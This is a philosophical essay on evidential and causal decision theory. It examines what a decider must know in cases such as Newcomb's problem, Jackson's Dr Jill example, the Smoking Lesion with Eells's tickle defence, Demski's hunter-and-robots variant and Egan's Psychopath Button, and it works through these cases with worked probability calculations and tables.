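The absent-minded driver shows why advice and design can't always be separated. If an adviser stood at both exits and told him each time to continue with probability 1/3, his average payoff would fall from 4/3 to 1. The driver wants the same thing at both exits, so this is bad advice by his own standards, and the adviser should have considered that she would give it twice. The blackmail case is harder because the policy of refusing benefits him in histories where the letter never comes, and someone who is holding the letter can reasonably ask why those histories should matter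 to him now.

The engineer might also change what the machine wants instead of how it decides. In Schwarz's version of the twins' dilemma, each prisoner serves five years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose each cares as much about her twin's sentence as about her own. If the twin stays silent, staying silent cuts the total from ten years to two, and if the twin confesses, the total is ten either way. CDT then recommends silence. Likewise, a machine that would rather be ruined than give in to a blackmailer could follow CDT and still refuse to pay. A theorist who asks what to build therefore has to say which cases the machine will meet, how often it will meet each, and whether the engineer may alter its desires.

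## Deciding what the decider is told

After settling what the decider is choosing between, the theorist must settle what the decider knows. The 2009 essay gives a simple rule, which is that the decider must know whatever the theorist knows. There is a good reason for the rule, but a theorist who followed it strictly would have to give up Newcomb's problem and nearly every other case in which someone chooses without knowing all the relevant facts.

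### The best treatment and the rational one

When we call a choice irrational, we criticise how the person made it, and we can't fairly criticise her for ignoring a fact she couldn't have known.

The philosopher Frank Jackson published a well-known example in 1991, which Feldman retells in discussing whether utilitarians should judge acts by their expected results. Dr Jill has to choose one of three treatments for her patient John. Treatment A will relieve his illness without curing it. One of B and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and she can't tell which is which. Suppose that relief is worth 60, a complete cure 100 and death −1,000:

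| | B is the cure | C is the cure |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment A | 60 | 60 |
| Treatment B | 100 | −1,000 |
| Treatment C | −1,000 | 100 |

If B and C are equally likely to be the cure, each has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450. Jill should therefore choose A, even though she is certain that it is not the best treatment for John. Likewise, the person in the story about the trapped miners should block neither shaft, despite being certain that this is not the best option.

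If the theorist adds that C is in fact the cure, he knows something that Jill doesn't, which breaks the critic's rule. But the case is still sound, and Jill should still choose A. The theorist makes a mistake only if he calls her irrational for not choosing C, or rejects a theory because it recommends A. The argument from fairness therefore supports a weaker rule than the critic's. The theorist may know more than the decider, as long as he doesn't use the extra knowledge to judge her.

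A theorist who hides a fact from the decider must also specify how likely the decider thinks each possibility is. If Jill were 97% sure that C was the cure, C would be worth 0.97 × 100 + 0.03 × (−1,000) = 67, and she should choose it over A. C becomes the better choice when her confidence rises above about 96.4%.

A test that identified the cure would let Jill count on 100 instead of 60, so on this scale it would be worth up to 40 to her. That gives her a reason to order the test if she can, but it doesn't give the theorist a reason to rewrite the case.

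### The friend behind the boxes

Cavalcanti (2009), in *Causation, decision theory, and Bell's theorem*, discusses a version of Newcomb's problem that Schlesinger put forward in 1974, in which an all-knowing well-wisher can see into the opaque box and advise the decider. Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more whatever the opaque box contains, so the well-wisher would always advise it, and it seems foolish to ignore a friend who knows more. Nozick had already imagined a friend sitting behind the boxes. As Neal observes, the friend doesn't have to speak, or even exist, because the decider knows what the advice would be.

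Cavalcanti replies that the advice contains no information, because the friend would say "take both" whatever he saw. The advice therefore doesn't change the decider's probabilities, and EDT still recommends one box.

This is correct, but a two-boxer doesn't need the advice to be informative. His point is that the decider already knows what a better-informed person with the same aims would conclude.

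Jackson's example shows that this argument needs care. Jill could be sure that an all-knowing colleague would never recommend A, yet A is the right choice for her. He would recommend B in one situation and C in the other, so she can't act on his advice without hearing it. The friend behind the boxes, however, would give the same advice whatever the boxes contained. The two-boxer therefore relies on the narrower principle that if an act would be best whatever you learned, it is best before you learn anything. Shafir and Tversky call this the sure-thing principle. It is close to dominance, and defenders of EDT reject both because the act may be evidence about what there is to learn.

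In John Pollock's version, the predictor relies on a gene, and before choosing, the decider can take a genetic test that shows which variant he has. Pollock claims that the decider should take both boxes whatever the test shows. He concludes that the decider should also take both without the test, and so shouldn't pay $500 for it.

Neal reports Arif Ahmed's answer that the decider faces a different problem after the test. His choice is a sign of what is in the box before the test but not afterwards, so a different act can be rational. Anyone who assumes that this change doesn't matter, because the decider has learned nothing new about what causes what, begs the question against EDT.

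Ahmed's answer is consistent, but it commits the follower of EDT to an odd attitude to information. Suppose that the test is free, that half of all players have each variant, that the box is full for everyone with the one-boxing variant, and that deciding to take the test is no evidence about which variant one has. A decider who takes the test and then takes both boxes expects $501,000. Under EDT, one-boxing without the test is worth $900,000 if the predictor is 90% accurate, so he should refuse the test and even pay up to $399,000 to avoid it. A follower of CDT has no use for the test but wouldn't pay to avoid it. A defender of EDT can say that the test, besides giving information, removes the connection that made one-boxing good news. That explains the result, but many people will still find it strange to pay to avoid learning what the decider would most like to know.

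### Causes that must stay hidden

Cavalcanti concludes more generally from the well-wisher that a Newcomb problem can exist only if the decider lacks the information about the relevant causes, even if other people have it. Otherwise he could learn the forecast and do the opposite, like the contrary decider who faces transparent boxes, and the predictor could no longer be accurate whatever he chose.

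The same condition applies to computer programs. A predictor can forecast what a program will do by running a copy of it with the same inputs. If the program can examine all the relevant parts of its own algorithm, it may know the predictor's forecast in advance. According to Cavalcanti, a program that knew this would never face a Newcomb problem, so the knowledge wouldn't help it do better in one.

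Usually the theorist decides what to hide from the decider. But Cavalcanti describes a quantum version in which, on one interpretation of quantum theory, nobody could know the relevant causes even in principle, because anyone who did could use them to send signals faster than light.

Letting the decider see that the box is full causes a second problem, even if he has no wish to defy the predictor. If he always takes one box, the predictor will be right about him. But he already knows what the box contains, so he learns nothing about the contents from his choice. Both theories therefore recommend taking both boxes, and the case no longer distinguishes between them.

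It takes a lot of information to bring this about. Suppose that an informant looks into the box and tells the decider that it is full. The informant sometimes makes mistakes, and makes them equally often about full and empty boxes, whatever the player goes on to choose. The predictor is again 90% accurate. To find the chance that the box is full if the decider takes one box, we compare true reports of a full box with false ones. With an informant who is right 99% of the time, this gives

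0.9 × 0.99 / (0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.01) = 0.9989

The corresponding chance for two-boxing is 0.9167. EDT's values are then:

| How often the informant is right | One box | Both boxes | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $900,000 | $101,000 | One box |
| 90% | $987,805 | $501,000 | One box |
| 99% | $998,879 | $917,667 | One box |
| 99.99% | $999,989 | $1,000,101 | Both boxes |

CDT recommends both boxes in every row. EDT recommends them only once the informant's accuracy reaches slightly less than 9,999 in 10,000, because with these prizes even a small remaining connection between the choice and the contents is worth more than $1,000. The case therefore stays useful even if the decider learns a good deal about the contents, as long as the decider is not close to certain.

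### A decider who knows what he will do

The critic's rule fails most completely when the fact is the decision itself. A theorist who has worked out what EDT recommends knows what a successful follower of EDT will do. If he told the decider this before deliberation began, and the decider believed him, Levi's worry about deciders who are certain what they will do would apply.

One participant in an online debate about logical counterfactuals, which are claims about what would follow if something logically impossible were true, considered a decider with a complete description of the world and of himself. Only one act fits that description, so the question of what he should do has a trivial answer. A less complete description may also leave only one act, such as one that tells him which option has the highest utility and that he always picks it. On this view, he faces a real decision problem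 only when we erase enough information that at least two acts fit what remains.

It is hard to say which of the decider's information to erase. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, the decider sees the million, and the predictor never makes a mistake. He can then infer that he will take one box. If we erase the fact that the predictor is perfect and say that it is 99% accurate, he still sees the million, and both EDT and CDT recommend taking both boxes. If we instead erase what he sees in the boxes, we have the usual Newcomb problem, in which EDT recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both. The other participant objected that "forgetting" explains little because it leaves so many of these choices open.

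That participant also denied that anyone has to erase anything. A decision procedure can go through a list of possible acts, and all of them stay on the list even if someone can prove which one the procedure will select. It can be useful to consider an act that contradicts what the decider knows. Suppose a cook serves only dishes she predicts her guest will eat. When a dish he dislikes arrives, he can infer that he will eat it. But if he were the sort of guest who refuses such dishes, she would never have served it.

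A decider that considers impossible acts can choose badly if it reasons about them in the wrong way. Suppose a program has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill, and can prove things about its own code. If it proves that it will take the $5, the statement "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true in ordinary logic, because its first half is false. If the program compares its options using such statements, it will then take the $5, as it proved it would.

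One remedy is to make the program take the other bill whenever it proves which bill it will take. If the program proves only true statements, it can never find such a proof, because finding one would make the conclusion false. The program therefore remains uncertain about its choice until it chooses, which is roughly what Levi thought deliberation requires.

Whichever participant was right, a theorist who wants to apply EDT to a case must leave the decider uncertain about his own act, and must not supply facts from which he can deduce it. This is because EDT's conditional probabilities are undefined for an act with zero probability.

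### When the decider knows his category

Facts that are harmless separately can also reveal the forecast when the decider knows them all. In Neal's two-category example, the predictor forecasts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of people in the larger one, which makes its forecasts 77% accurate.

Suppose a player in the larger category knows his category and the 13.9% figure. His probability that the box is full is 0.139 whichever option he takes. One-boxing is therefore worth 0.139 × $1,000,000 = $139,000 and two-boxing is worth $140,000, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. A well-informed player in the smaller category knows that his box is full and should also take both. The predictor is 77% accurate about players in general, but the player in the larger category can't use that figure. For him, the probability of a correct forecast is 0.139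 if he takes one box and 0.861 if he takes both. These probabilities add up to 1, and EDT recommends one box only if the sum is above 1.001.

Neal works out which combinations of facts undermine the thought experiment if the player knows them. The player may know the categories, their sizes, how many members of each take one box and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for each, as long as he doesn't know his own category. He could plausibly not know it if the categories depend on brain volume or gene variants, but hardly if they depend on age or height.

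The problem can also survive if the player knows his category but has little idea how people in each category choose. Neal calculates what such a player should believe when there are two categories and the predictor is 70% accurate. The player begins by treating every combination of one-boxing rates as equally likely, and then discards the combinations that would make 70% accuracy impossible. His probability that the forecast is right, which is the same whether he takes one box or both, depends on how common his category is:

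| Share of people in the player's category | Probability that the forecast is right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.717 |
| 60% | 0.727 |
| 50% | 0.700 |
| 40% | 0.660 |
| 20% | 0.631 |

When the categories are equally large, nothing he knows distinguishes one from the other, so learning which is his makes no difference.

If the player starts with definite opinions about how people in each category choose, the figures can move much further. In one of Neal's examples, a player in a category that contains 20% of people should give the forecast a 76.9% chance of being right if he takes one box, but only 28.7% if he takes both. This violates the condition that nothing the player knows should alter the 70% figure. The two theories still disagree, however, because EDT values one-boxing at $769,000 and two-boxing at $714,000. So Neal's condition is stricter than a test of the theories requires. A theorist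 who relaxes it has to state the player's own probabilities and use them in the calculation instead of 70%.

### The philosophy student on the game show

A theorist can reveal the prediction to the decider without noticing. *The philosopher's paradox* (Viger, Hoefer and Viger, 2019) sets Newcomb's problem on a game show, where an oracle called Cassandra interviews the contestants beforehand and predicts their choices with 99% accuracy. The first contestant, a single parent, takes one box and wins $1,000,000, while a group of philosophy students scoff at her for leaving $1,000 behind. The second, a classmate of theirs, tells the host that Cassandra asked her only one question, about being a graduate student in philosophy. She takes both boxes, finds the opaque one empty, and leaves with $1,000, muttering that she would have got nothing if she had taken only that box.

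Viger and colleagues side with the parent, but Neal points out that the student can work out the forecast before she chooses. Cassandra based it on her studying philosophy, and her classmates have just made clear what philosophy students think of one-boxing. Suppose she thinks there is a 1% chance that the million is there. Her choice doesn't change that figure, because she would have given Cassandra the same answer either way. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 and two-boxing $11,000, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both, and her parting remark is correct.

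The results are a poor guide to whether the student made a mistake, though readers may still feel that she did because the parent wins a fortune and she goes home with very little. By the time she chose, neither option was likely to win her the million. Results would be just as poor a guide in Jackson's example, where a doctor who guessed and happened to cure John would have acted badly.

The story also fits badly with the argument it is meant to introduce. Viger and colleagues hold that a rational person's beliefs, desires and decisions are consistent over time, so the psychological make-up Cassandra detects in the interview also produces the choice. They compare this to a golf swing. The ball has already gone when the follow-through begins, but a golfer who intends to stop at that moment will hit the ball badly. The argument works only if the predictor can detect some difference between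 a student who will take one box and one who will take two. Cassandra can't do that by asking only what the student studies, because both students would give the same answer.

Viger and colleagues could have improved the example by leaving out the student's remark about the interview, since they say that a player needs to know only that the predictor is nearly always right and that this is no accident. Neal suggests a longer repair, in which the student has just started philosophy after a career in military intelligence, and her classmates keep their opinions to themselves. She may then treat her own choice as a sign of how philosophy students usually choose, and so of what Cassandra forecast. But if she thinks her old career makes her unlike the others, the 99% figure is no longer a guide to her own case, because Cassandra could be right about 99% of philosophy students without knowing how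 former intelligence officers behave.

### An observer's frequencies and a decider's probabilities

The philosopher Ellery Eells distinguished "Type-A" beliefs, which concern a player picked at random, from "Type-B" beliefs, which concern the particular person who is deciding. In this example, an observer who counts past games can form Type-A beliefs, but the decider has to use Type-B beliefs.

Neal's conditions (i) and (k) reflect a similar distinction. Together they allow an observer's frequency to stand in for the decider's probability when, for each act A:

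P(the forecast is right | A, and everything the decider knows) = the share of correct forecasts among people who did A

In practice, this means that the decider accepts the record as genuine, that the predictor treated him as it treated the people in the record, and that, given his act, nothing else he knows would change the figure.

In another example from Viger and colleagues, a contestant falls ill just before the show, and a friend whom the predictor, Cassandra, has never interviewed plays instead. Cassandra's record is as good as ever, but it is not evidence of how the friend's choice relates to the contents of the box. If the friend is 80% confident that Cassandra expected the original contestant to take one box, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing $801,000. Even Viger and colleagues, who defend one-boxing in the usual problem, agree that the friend should take both boxes.

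A decider's other knowledge can weaken the connection between choice and forecast without eliminating it. Neal considers players who fall into two equally large categories that the predictor uses, and who also belong to private groups that it doesn't use, such as people who have read Nozick's paper. If the predictor is right 70% of the time overall, and players start with the same ignorance about how people choose, members of a private group that contains 20% of people should give the forecast only about a 56% chance of being right, which is still enough for EDT to recommend taking one box.

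Some deciders may think they are exempt because they reason well. Pollock at first supposed that the gene inclines people towards a choice only while they haven't solved the problem. A fully rational player would then take both boxes whichever variant of the gene he had, and would average $501,000. Neal replies that such a player doesn't believe that two-boxing will probably leave him with only $1,000, so he isn't facing a Newcomb problem. That seems right, so a theorist who quotes a predictor's record also needs to say that it holds for people who think carefully.

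It is also possible for the decider's probabilities to fit the problem when the observer's frequencies don't. Neal invents an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone in a population, such as the adults of Toronto. If most of them would take one box, it fills every box. If most would take both, it fills none. The players know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and they consider each equally likely. A player who thinks himself a typical Torontonian can treat his own choice as evidence. If he takes one box, the probability that one-boxers are in the majority is

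0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

By the same reasoning, if he takes both boxes, the probability that two-boxers are in the majority is also 0.8. EDT values one-boxing at $800,000 and two-boxing at $201,000, so it recommends one box, while CDT recommends two.

An observer who counted the results would find that the forecasts were right about everyone who made one choice and wrong about everyone who made the other. Neither rate, 100% or 0%, is the player's own probability that the forecast is right. The observer would also find that two-boxers always got $1,000 more than one-boxers, since everyone's opaque box has the same contents. The usual objection that two-boxers end up poorer therefore doesn't apply here, although EDT recommends one-boxing as clearly as it does in the original problem.

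### A narrower rule

The theorist needs a rule that excludes the bet on the weighted coin but allows Jackson's example and Newcomb's problem. The critic's rule can do this if it distinguishes information about the set-up (the case's rules, mechanism and probabilities) from information about the actual state (what holds this time, such as which treatment is the cure or whether the box is full). Under the revised rule, the theorist must tell the decider the information about the set-up on which the verdict relies, and must state openly which information about the actual state he withholds.

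| Case | What the theorist withholds | Does his verdict rely on it? |
|---|---|---|
| He calls it foolish to refuse the bet on the weighted coin | The coin's bias | Yes |
| He says that Dr Jill should choose treatment A | Which treatment is the cure | No |
| He says how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem | The forecast | No |
| He calls two-boxing irrational because of a hidden trapdoor | The trapdoor | Yes |

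The coin's bias and the trapdoor are part of the set-up, so the decider must know about them before the theorist can fairly criticise him. A follower of CDT would take only one box if he knew about the trapdoor.

In a properly stated Newcomb problem, the decider also knows that the decision and the forecast are linked, and how strongly. The theorist withholds only the forecast, and can withhold it from readers too.

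The rule makes the boundary between set-up and state seem clearer than it is. In the Toronto game, the share of one-boxers describes the population, but it also settles what is in every box. In the category scheme, the player can safely know either his category or the predictor's figure of 13.9%, but not both. The theorist therefore has to consider what the decider could infer from all the shared facts together, which he can check by calculating the probability of each state given each act and those facts. If the probabilities are the same for every act, EDT and CDT will agree, and the case can't be used to choose between them. The game show fails this check even though the host never announces the forecast.

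Telling the decider the facts may also not be enough, because he may have all the evidence he needs and still be unable to work out what it implies, as when his choice depends on the sum of the digits in his phone number. Feldman doubts, for a related reason, that utilitarianism becomes more practical if people have to maximise expected rather than actual utility. The theorist can deal with this limitation by stating the probabilities that the decider actually assigns, or by stipulating that he can calculate without limit.

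The decider's beliefs don't have to be true, unless the theorist wants to use people's winnings to show which choice makes them richer. Shafir and Tversky's participants believed in an imaginary program, but we can still ask whether they chose sensibly given that belief.

The rule also doesn't cover everything a decider knows. In the Smoking Lesion, the theorist can withhold whether Susan has the lesion, but Susan knows without being told that she wants a cigarette.

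## Allowing for what the decider learns about himself

Susan, the decider in the Smoking Lesion, can't tell whether she has the lesion, but she can tell that she wants to smoke. If the lesion works by making people want to smoke, her desire is already evidence that she has it. Smoking might then add no evidence, in which case EDT would not recommend abstaining. A theorist who uses the case against EDT therefore has to say how the lesion affects people and what Susan knows about her own desires.

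### The missing desire

The 2009 essay argues that the usual description stops the decider from using this evidence. Cigarettes are easy to find and afford, so whether people smoke depends largely on whether they want to. People without the desire decide against smoking, and people with it smoke if they think the risk is low enough. Whatever causes both smoking and cancer must therefore be closely connected with the desire. In one version of the case, this common cause is a gene that gives people a taste for cigarettes. A follower of EDT who notices this taste in herself should conclude that she probably has the gene. According to the essay, it is then obvious that she should smoke.

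Smoking can be correlated with the gene in the whole population but not among people who have the same desires. The essay therefore goes too far when it calls the case contradictory on the grounds that it requires the decision to be both correlated and uncorrelated with the desire. A case that doesn't mention the desire is incomplete, and it can be completed in more than one way.

Ellery Eells published a fuller version of the argument in his 1982 book *Rational Decision and Causality*. Philosophers call it the tickle defence, after the suggestion that a lesion might cause a noticeable tickle or urge before a person smokes.

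### A craving that screens off the lesion

Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 people have the lesion, and that 90% of carriers and 10% of everyone else crave cigarettes. Whether or not they have the lesion, 80% of people with the craving smoke, as do 10% of people without the craving.

| | Have the lesion | Don't have it | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craving, smokes | 144 | 64 | 69% |
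| Craving, abstains | 36 | 16 | 69% |
| No craving, smokes | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| No craving, abstains | 18 | 648 | 3% |

If we ignore the craving, smoking looks like strong evidence of the lesion. Of the 282 smokers, 146 have the lesion, a probability of about 0.52. Of the 718 abstainers, 54 have it, a probability of about 0.08. But among people who feel the craving, the probability is 0.69 for smokers and abstainers alike. The craving screens off the lesion from the act, which means that once someone knows whether he feels the craving, his act is no further evidence about the lesion.

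Suppose that smoking is worth 1 to Susan, that cancer is worth −100, and that everyone with the lesion gets cancer and nobody else does. If she could use only the figures for the whole population, smoking would be worth 1 − 51.8 = −50.8 under EDT and abstaining −7.5. But she feels the craving, so smoking is worth 1 − 69.2 = −68.2 and abstaining −69.2. EDT now recommends smoking by a margin of 1, as CDT does.

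Susan's prospects are much worse than she would have thought before she noticed the craving, but she has that bad news whatever she does next.

### Eells's general argument

Eells didn't need the lesion to cause a physical sensation. He held that a common cause can influence a rational person's choice only by influencing the beliefs and desires on which she bases it. He also assumed that she knows what these are. If L means that she has the lesion, and R describes her relevant beliefs and desires, then

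P(L | she smokes, R) = P(L | she abstains, R) = P(L | R)

Whatever the lesion did to her, she already knows the result, so her act adds nothing.

The same reasoning can change what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor relied only on which way the player was leaning an hour ago, and the player remembers this. Like the player who knows his category in Neal's example, he learns nothing about what is in the box from his choice, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

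Eells welcomed this result. In *Problema de Newcomb*, Fernandes (2020) presents the tickle defence as one of two attempts to revise EDT so that it agrees with CDT about which boxes to take. Gallow notes that Eells meant to defend EDT, whereas Bermúdez uses a closely related idea to deny that realistic Newcomb problems exist.

### Influences the decider can't detect

A tickle is harder to find in a case by Gibbard and Harper that Fernandes retells. King David wants Bathsheba, who is married to another man. Genes and childhood experiences determine whether a king has charisma. Kings who have it tend to act justly, while kings who lack it tend to act unjustly and to provoke revolts, though the unjust acts don't cause the revolts. David doesn't know whether he has charisma, and his desire for Bathsheba may not help him find out, since a charismatic king might want her just as much. If charisma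 affects how well a king resists temptation, David may have to see what he does to learn whether he has it.

Even if the decider can feel a craving, he may not learn enough from it. A participant in the online discussion *The Smoking Lesion* supposed that a person might know he had some desire to smoke, but find out whether it was strong enough only by seeing whether he smoked.

We can add this to the example by supposing that the craving is strong in 80% of the carriers who feel it but in only 20% of the non-carriers who feel it. People with a strong craving smoke 90% of the time and people with a weak one 40% of the time, but nobody can tell whether their own craving is strong or weak. Among people who feel a craving, 144 of the 184 smokers now have the lesion (78%), compared with 36 of the 76 abstainers (47%). For Susan, smoking is worth −77.3 and abstaining −47.4, so EDT again recommends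 abstaining although smoking does no harm.

Bas van Fraassen suggested a lesion that affects whether someone who intends to smoke actually does so. Ahmed, who endorses the tickle defence, replies that the decider's real option is then to try to smoke, according to *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*. Trying is not evidence of the lesion, even though succeeding may be, so EDT recommends trying. Schwarz accepts this reply.

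The lesion might also influence how people reason rather than what they want, for example by making carriers more easily persuaded by arguments for smoking. In later work, Eells replied that a decider can also learn from his own deliberation. After a first calculation, he knows which way he is leaning. If carriers tend to lean towards smoking, his leaning is new evidence about the lesion, and he should calculate again with it included. Eells called this kind of evidence a "metatickle". If the lesion affects the act only through the leaning, a decider who knows his leaning learns nothing more about the lesion from the act.

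Ahmed similarly suggests that someone who didn't know about his desire to smoke would discover it by deliberating, because he would become confident that he was going to smoke. Schwarz objects that confidence about the act doesn't remove the connection between the act and the lesion. On the original figures, if the decider can't detect his craving and becomes 90% sure that he will smoke, his probability of having the lesion rises to about 0.47. But it would be 0.52 if he smoked and 0.08 if he abstained, so smoking is still worse news. If he becomes certain that he will smoke, the probability of the lesion given abstaining is undefined, and EDT can't compare the acts.

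Eells's reply avoids this objection only if the leaning is as good a sign of the lesion as the act would be and still leaves both acts possible. That may be true of some lesions, but it need not be true of all.

### Must a rational decider know his own desires?

Ahmed cites Horwich for the idea that people can't apply a decision theory unless they know their own probabilities and utilities. Schwarz replies that EDT and CDT require someone to choose the best act given his actual beliefs and desires, but don't require him to know what those beliefs and desires are. In the same way, a native speaker can form correct sentences without being able to state the rules of grammar.

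Ahmed has another argument that assumes less self-knowledge. Suppose the decider knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if he abstains, it will be for this reason. If he abstains, he learns only that he is inclined to follow EDT. That is no evidence about the gene, so smoking can't be worse news after all.

This argument doesn't apply to Schwarz's "Smoking Lesion 2". In this version, the gene causes cancer and a desire to smoke so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. Non-carriers have at most a weak desire to smoke. The decider doesn't have the gene, but he doesn't know this and can't tell how strong his desire is. For all he knows, he is a carrier and would prefer smoking with cancer to neither, so he doesn't know that smoking is bad news, which Ahmed's argument requires him to know.

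Suppose, for example, that 200 of 1,000 people have the gene. Smoking is worth 200 to these carriers and 1 to everyone else, and cancer is worth −100 to everyone. If everyone follows EDT, the carriers smoke, because 200 − 100 is more than 0, and the other 800 people abstain, because smoking would be a sure sign of cancer. Each of the 800 loses a pleasure worth 1 and gains nothing by abstaining.

Schwarz isn't fully convinced that his version of Smoking Lesion is coherent, but he sees no obvious fault in it. It doesn't seem to require an impossible psychology, since people are often wrong about how much they want something. Its correlation also persists when everyone follows EDT, which is not true of every version.

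### Robots that can't look inside themselves

Abram Demski thinks the usual Smoking Lesion fails this check. He calls it ill-posed in *Smoking Lesion Steelman* (Demski 2017), an online essay that tries to build the strongest version of the case. The usual version stipulates that people with the lesion are more likely to smoke, but followers of EDT who accept the description wouldn't be inclined to smoke, with or without the lesion. The objection is sound if everyone in the population follows EDT and has the same preferences. If Susan is unusual in following EDT, the statistics can be true of other people, but she has reason to doubt that they apply to her.

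In Demski's version, each robot has two parts. One part holds the robot's beliefs, and the other uses those beliefs and the robot's utilities to choose an act. The belief part has no information about the utilities and can't observe the calculation, so there is no tickle.

Half the robots enjoy smoking, which is worth 10 to them. The other half have no interest in it and value it at −1 because of the expense. A hunter has a list of the robots that enjoy smoking and destroys all of them, whether they smoke or not. Every robot values being destroyed at −100. All the robots know these facts, but none knows which kind it is.

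Suppose that all the robots follow EDT, but occasionally smoke by accident. If the two kinds smoked equally often, smoking would be no evidence of being on the list, and those that enjoy it would smoke. But they would stop if they were the only ones smoking, because smoking would then be a sure sign of destruction. A commenter on the essay calculated that, with equal numbers of each kind, this settles where the smoking-lovers smoke one and a half times as often as the others, which is still hardly ever. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being on the list, compared with about 50% for one that abstains. For a smoking-lover, smoking is therefore worth 10 − 60 = −50, the same as abstaining.

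Under CDT, the chance of destruction is 50% for both acts, so smoking is worth −40 to a smoking-lover and abstaining is worth −50. Followers of CDT smoke and enjoy it, and the hunter destroys no more of them than he would have anyway.

Demski takes this to support the general idea that CDT makes up for what a decider can't know about the influences on his choice. If he knew all of them, both theories would give him the same advice, because those facts would screen off any misleading correlation. When he can't know them, EDT may mislead him, and CDT corrects the mistake by ignoring the correlations that the missing facts would have screened off. Demski admits that the robots are badly designed and that the conclusion may depend on the details of their ignorance.

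In a comment, Johannes Treutlein described similar robots for which CDT does worse. A smoking-lover now gets 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it, but −90 if it survives, because smoking eventually makes it ill. The robots don't care about being destroyed, abstaining is worth 0, and the others value smoking at −100. Under CDT, a smoking-lover gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list, so smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40 and it abstains. Under EDT, it smokes, because it correctly reasons that only a smoking-lover would ever smoke, so if it smokes, it must be on the list and will get 10.

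Treutlein attributed the problem in both cases to how the robots calculate. A smoking-lover assigns some probability to being the other kind of robot, but uses a smoking-lover's utilities even for that possibility. The calculation therefore relies on a fact the robot is supposed not to know. If the robots in Demski's case used each kind's own utilities, smoking would be worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and abstaining −50. Both kinds would therefore smoke. Smoking would then be no evidence of a robot's kind, so EDT and CDT would agree.

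Another commenter defended CDT's advice in Treutlein's case with a story about a magic sword that helps good people and torments evil ones. Someone who doesn't know whether he is good might feel a warm glow when he imagines holding the sword and take that as a sign that it is safe. But the commenter thought this person would be using information that the case doesn't give him. A theorist who describes such deciders has to say whether they can learn from the results of their own calculations, because this can change what either theory recommends.

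A later online essay gives a more human example, in which a football fan keeps forgetting which of three teams he supports, but when he buys a mug on impulse it is nearly always his team's. Suppose the right mug is worth 10 to him and a wrong one −10, and his impulses are right 90% of the time. Under EDT, buying the mug he reaches for is worth 8. Under CDT, each mug has a one-in-three chance of being right and is worth about −3.3, so he buys nothing.

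The essay proposes that he should choose an act only if CDT would still recommend it once he knew he had chosen it. Philosophers call such an act ratifiable. If he has chosen a mug, it is probably the right one, so he has no reason to change his mind. If he has chosen to buy nothing, he still has no reason to, because he has learned nothing about his team. The rule permits both choices, which is a modest improvement on CDT's advice to leave without a mug.

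### The Psychopath Button

Egan's Psychopath Button is harder, because neither act is ratifiable. Paul, as before, wants psychopaths dead but thinks that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button. Suppose that pressing is worth 10 to him if he is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and that refraining is worth 0. If p is his probability of being a psychopath, pressing is worth

10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p = 10 − 110p

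At p = 0.05, this comes to 4.5, so CDT seems to recommend pressing. But if p rises above 1/11 (about 0.091), refraining is better.

Paul's probability p of being a psychopath can easily rise that far while he deliberates. Suppose he would be 90% sure of being a psychopath if he pressed, and 1% sure if he refrained. If q is his probability of pressing, then p = 0.9q + 0.01(1 − q).

| Probability that he will press | Probability that he is a psychopath | Value of pressing under CDT |
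|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 8.9 |
| 0.045 | 0.050 | 4.5 |
| 0.091 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.188 | −10.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.455 | −40.1 |
| 1 | 0.900 | −89.0 |

EDT uses only the last row to evaluate pressing. It values pressing at −89 and recommends refraining, whatever Paul expects to do.

Someone might object that Paul's desire to kill psychopaths is a "tickle" that already shows whether he is one. A theorist can block this objection by stipulating that nearly everyone has the desire but only psychopaths act on it.

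There is also a problem with stipulating both that Paul is confident he is not a psychopath and that pressing is rational. Schwarz points out in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* that if pressing were rational and Paul knew he was rational, he would know he would press, and would have to conclude that he was probably a psychopath. His initial confidence makes sense only if he hasn't finished deliberating or doubts that he will choose rationally.

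### Joyce's demand for all the free evidence

Joyce makes this point a condition on using CDT. A decider should act on CDT's calculation only after taking into account all the relevant evidence that is freely available to him. Paul can notice that he is leaning towards pressing, and this is evidence about the effects of pressing, so he mustn't act on the figure of 4.5 until he has taken that evidence into account.

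As he leans towards pressing, his probability of being a psychopath rises and pressing looks worse. Leaning back towards refraining has the opposite effect. His deliberation settles when his probability of pressing and his probability of being a psychopath are both 1/11, because both acts are then worth 0 and he has no reason to move in either direction.

It is less clear what Paul should do at this point. As Gallow explains, Joyce thinks a decider in such a tie may "pick" an act. Picking involves no further reasoning, and Paul doesn't reconsider as he finds himself moving towards one act.

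Schwarz prefers to say that CDT recommends a state of indecision rather than an act. He suggests that an unconscious, partly random process may select the act, or that being undecided may be no more than uncertainty about what one will do. If only psychopaths press, and pressing lowers a psychopath's utility by 90 instead of 100, as Schwarz assumes, Paul should be 10% inclined to press.

Cantwell (2010), in *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory*, also denies that Egan's cases refute CDT. He argues that CDT bases its advice on one description of the situation, while Egan judges that advice using another description that is inconsistent with the first. In Paul's case, CDT would be advising a man who is probably not a psychopath, while Egan would be judging the advice as if Paul had already decided to press. Cantwell accepts that CDT can recommend acts that look worse as soon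 as one decides on them, but he regards this as a problem about how intentions change.

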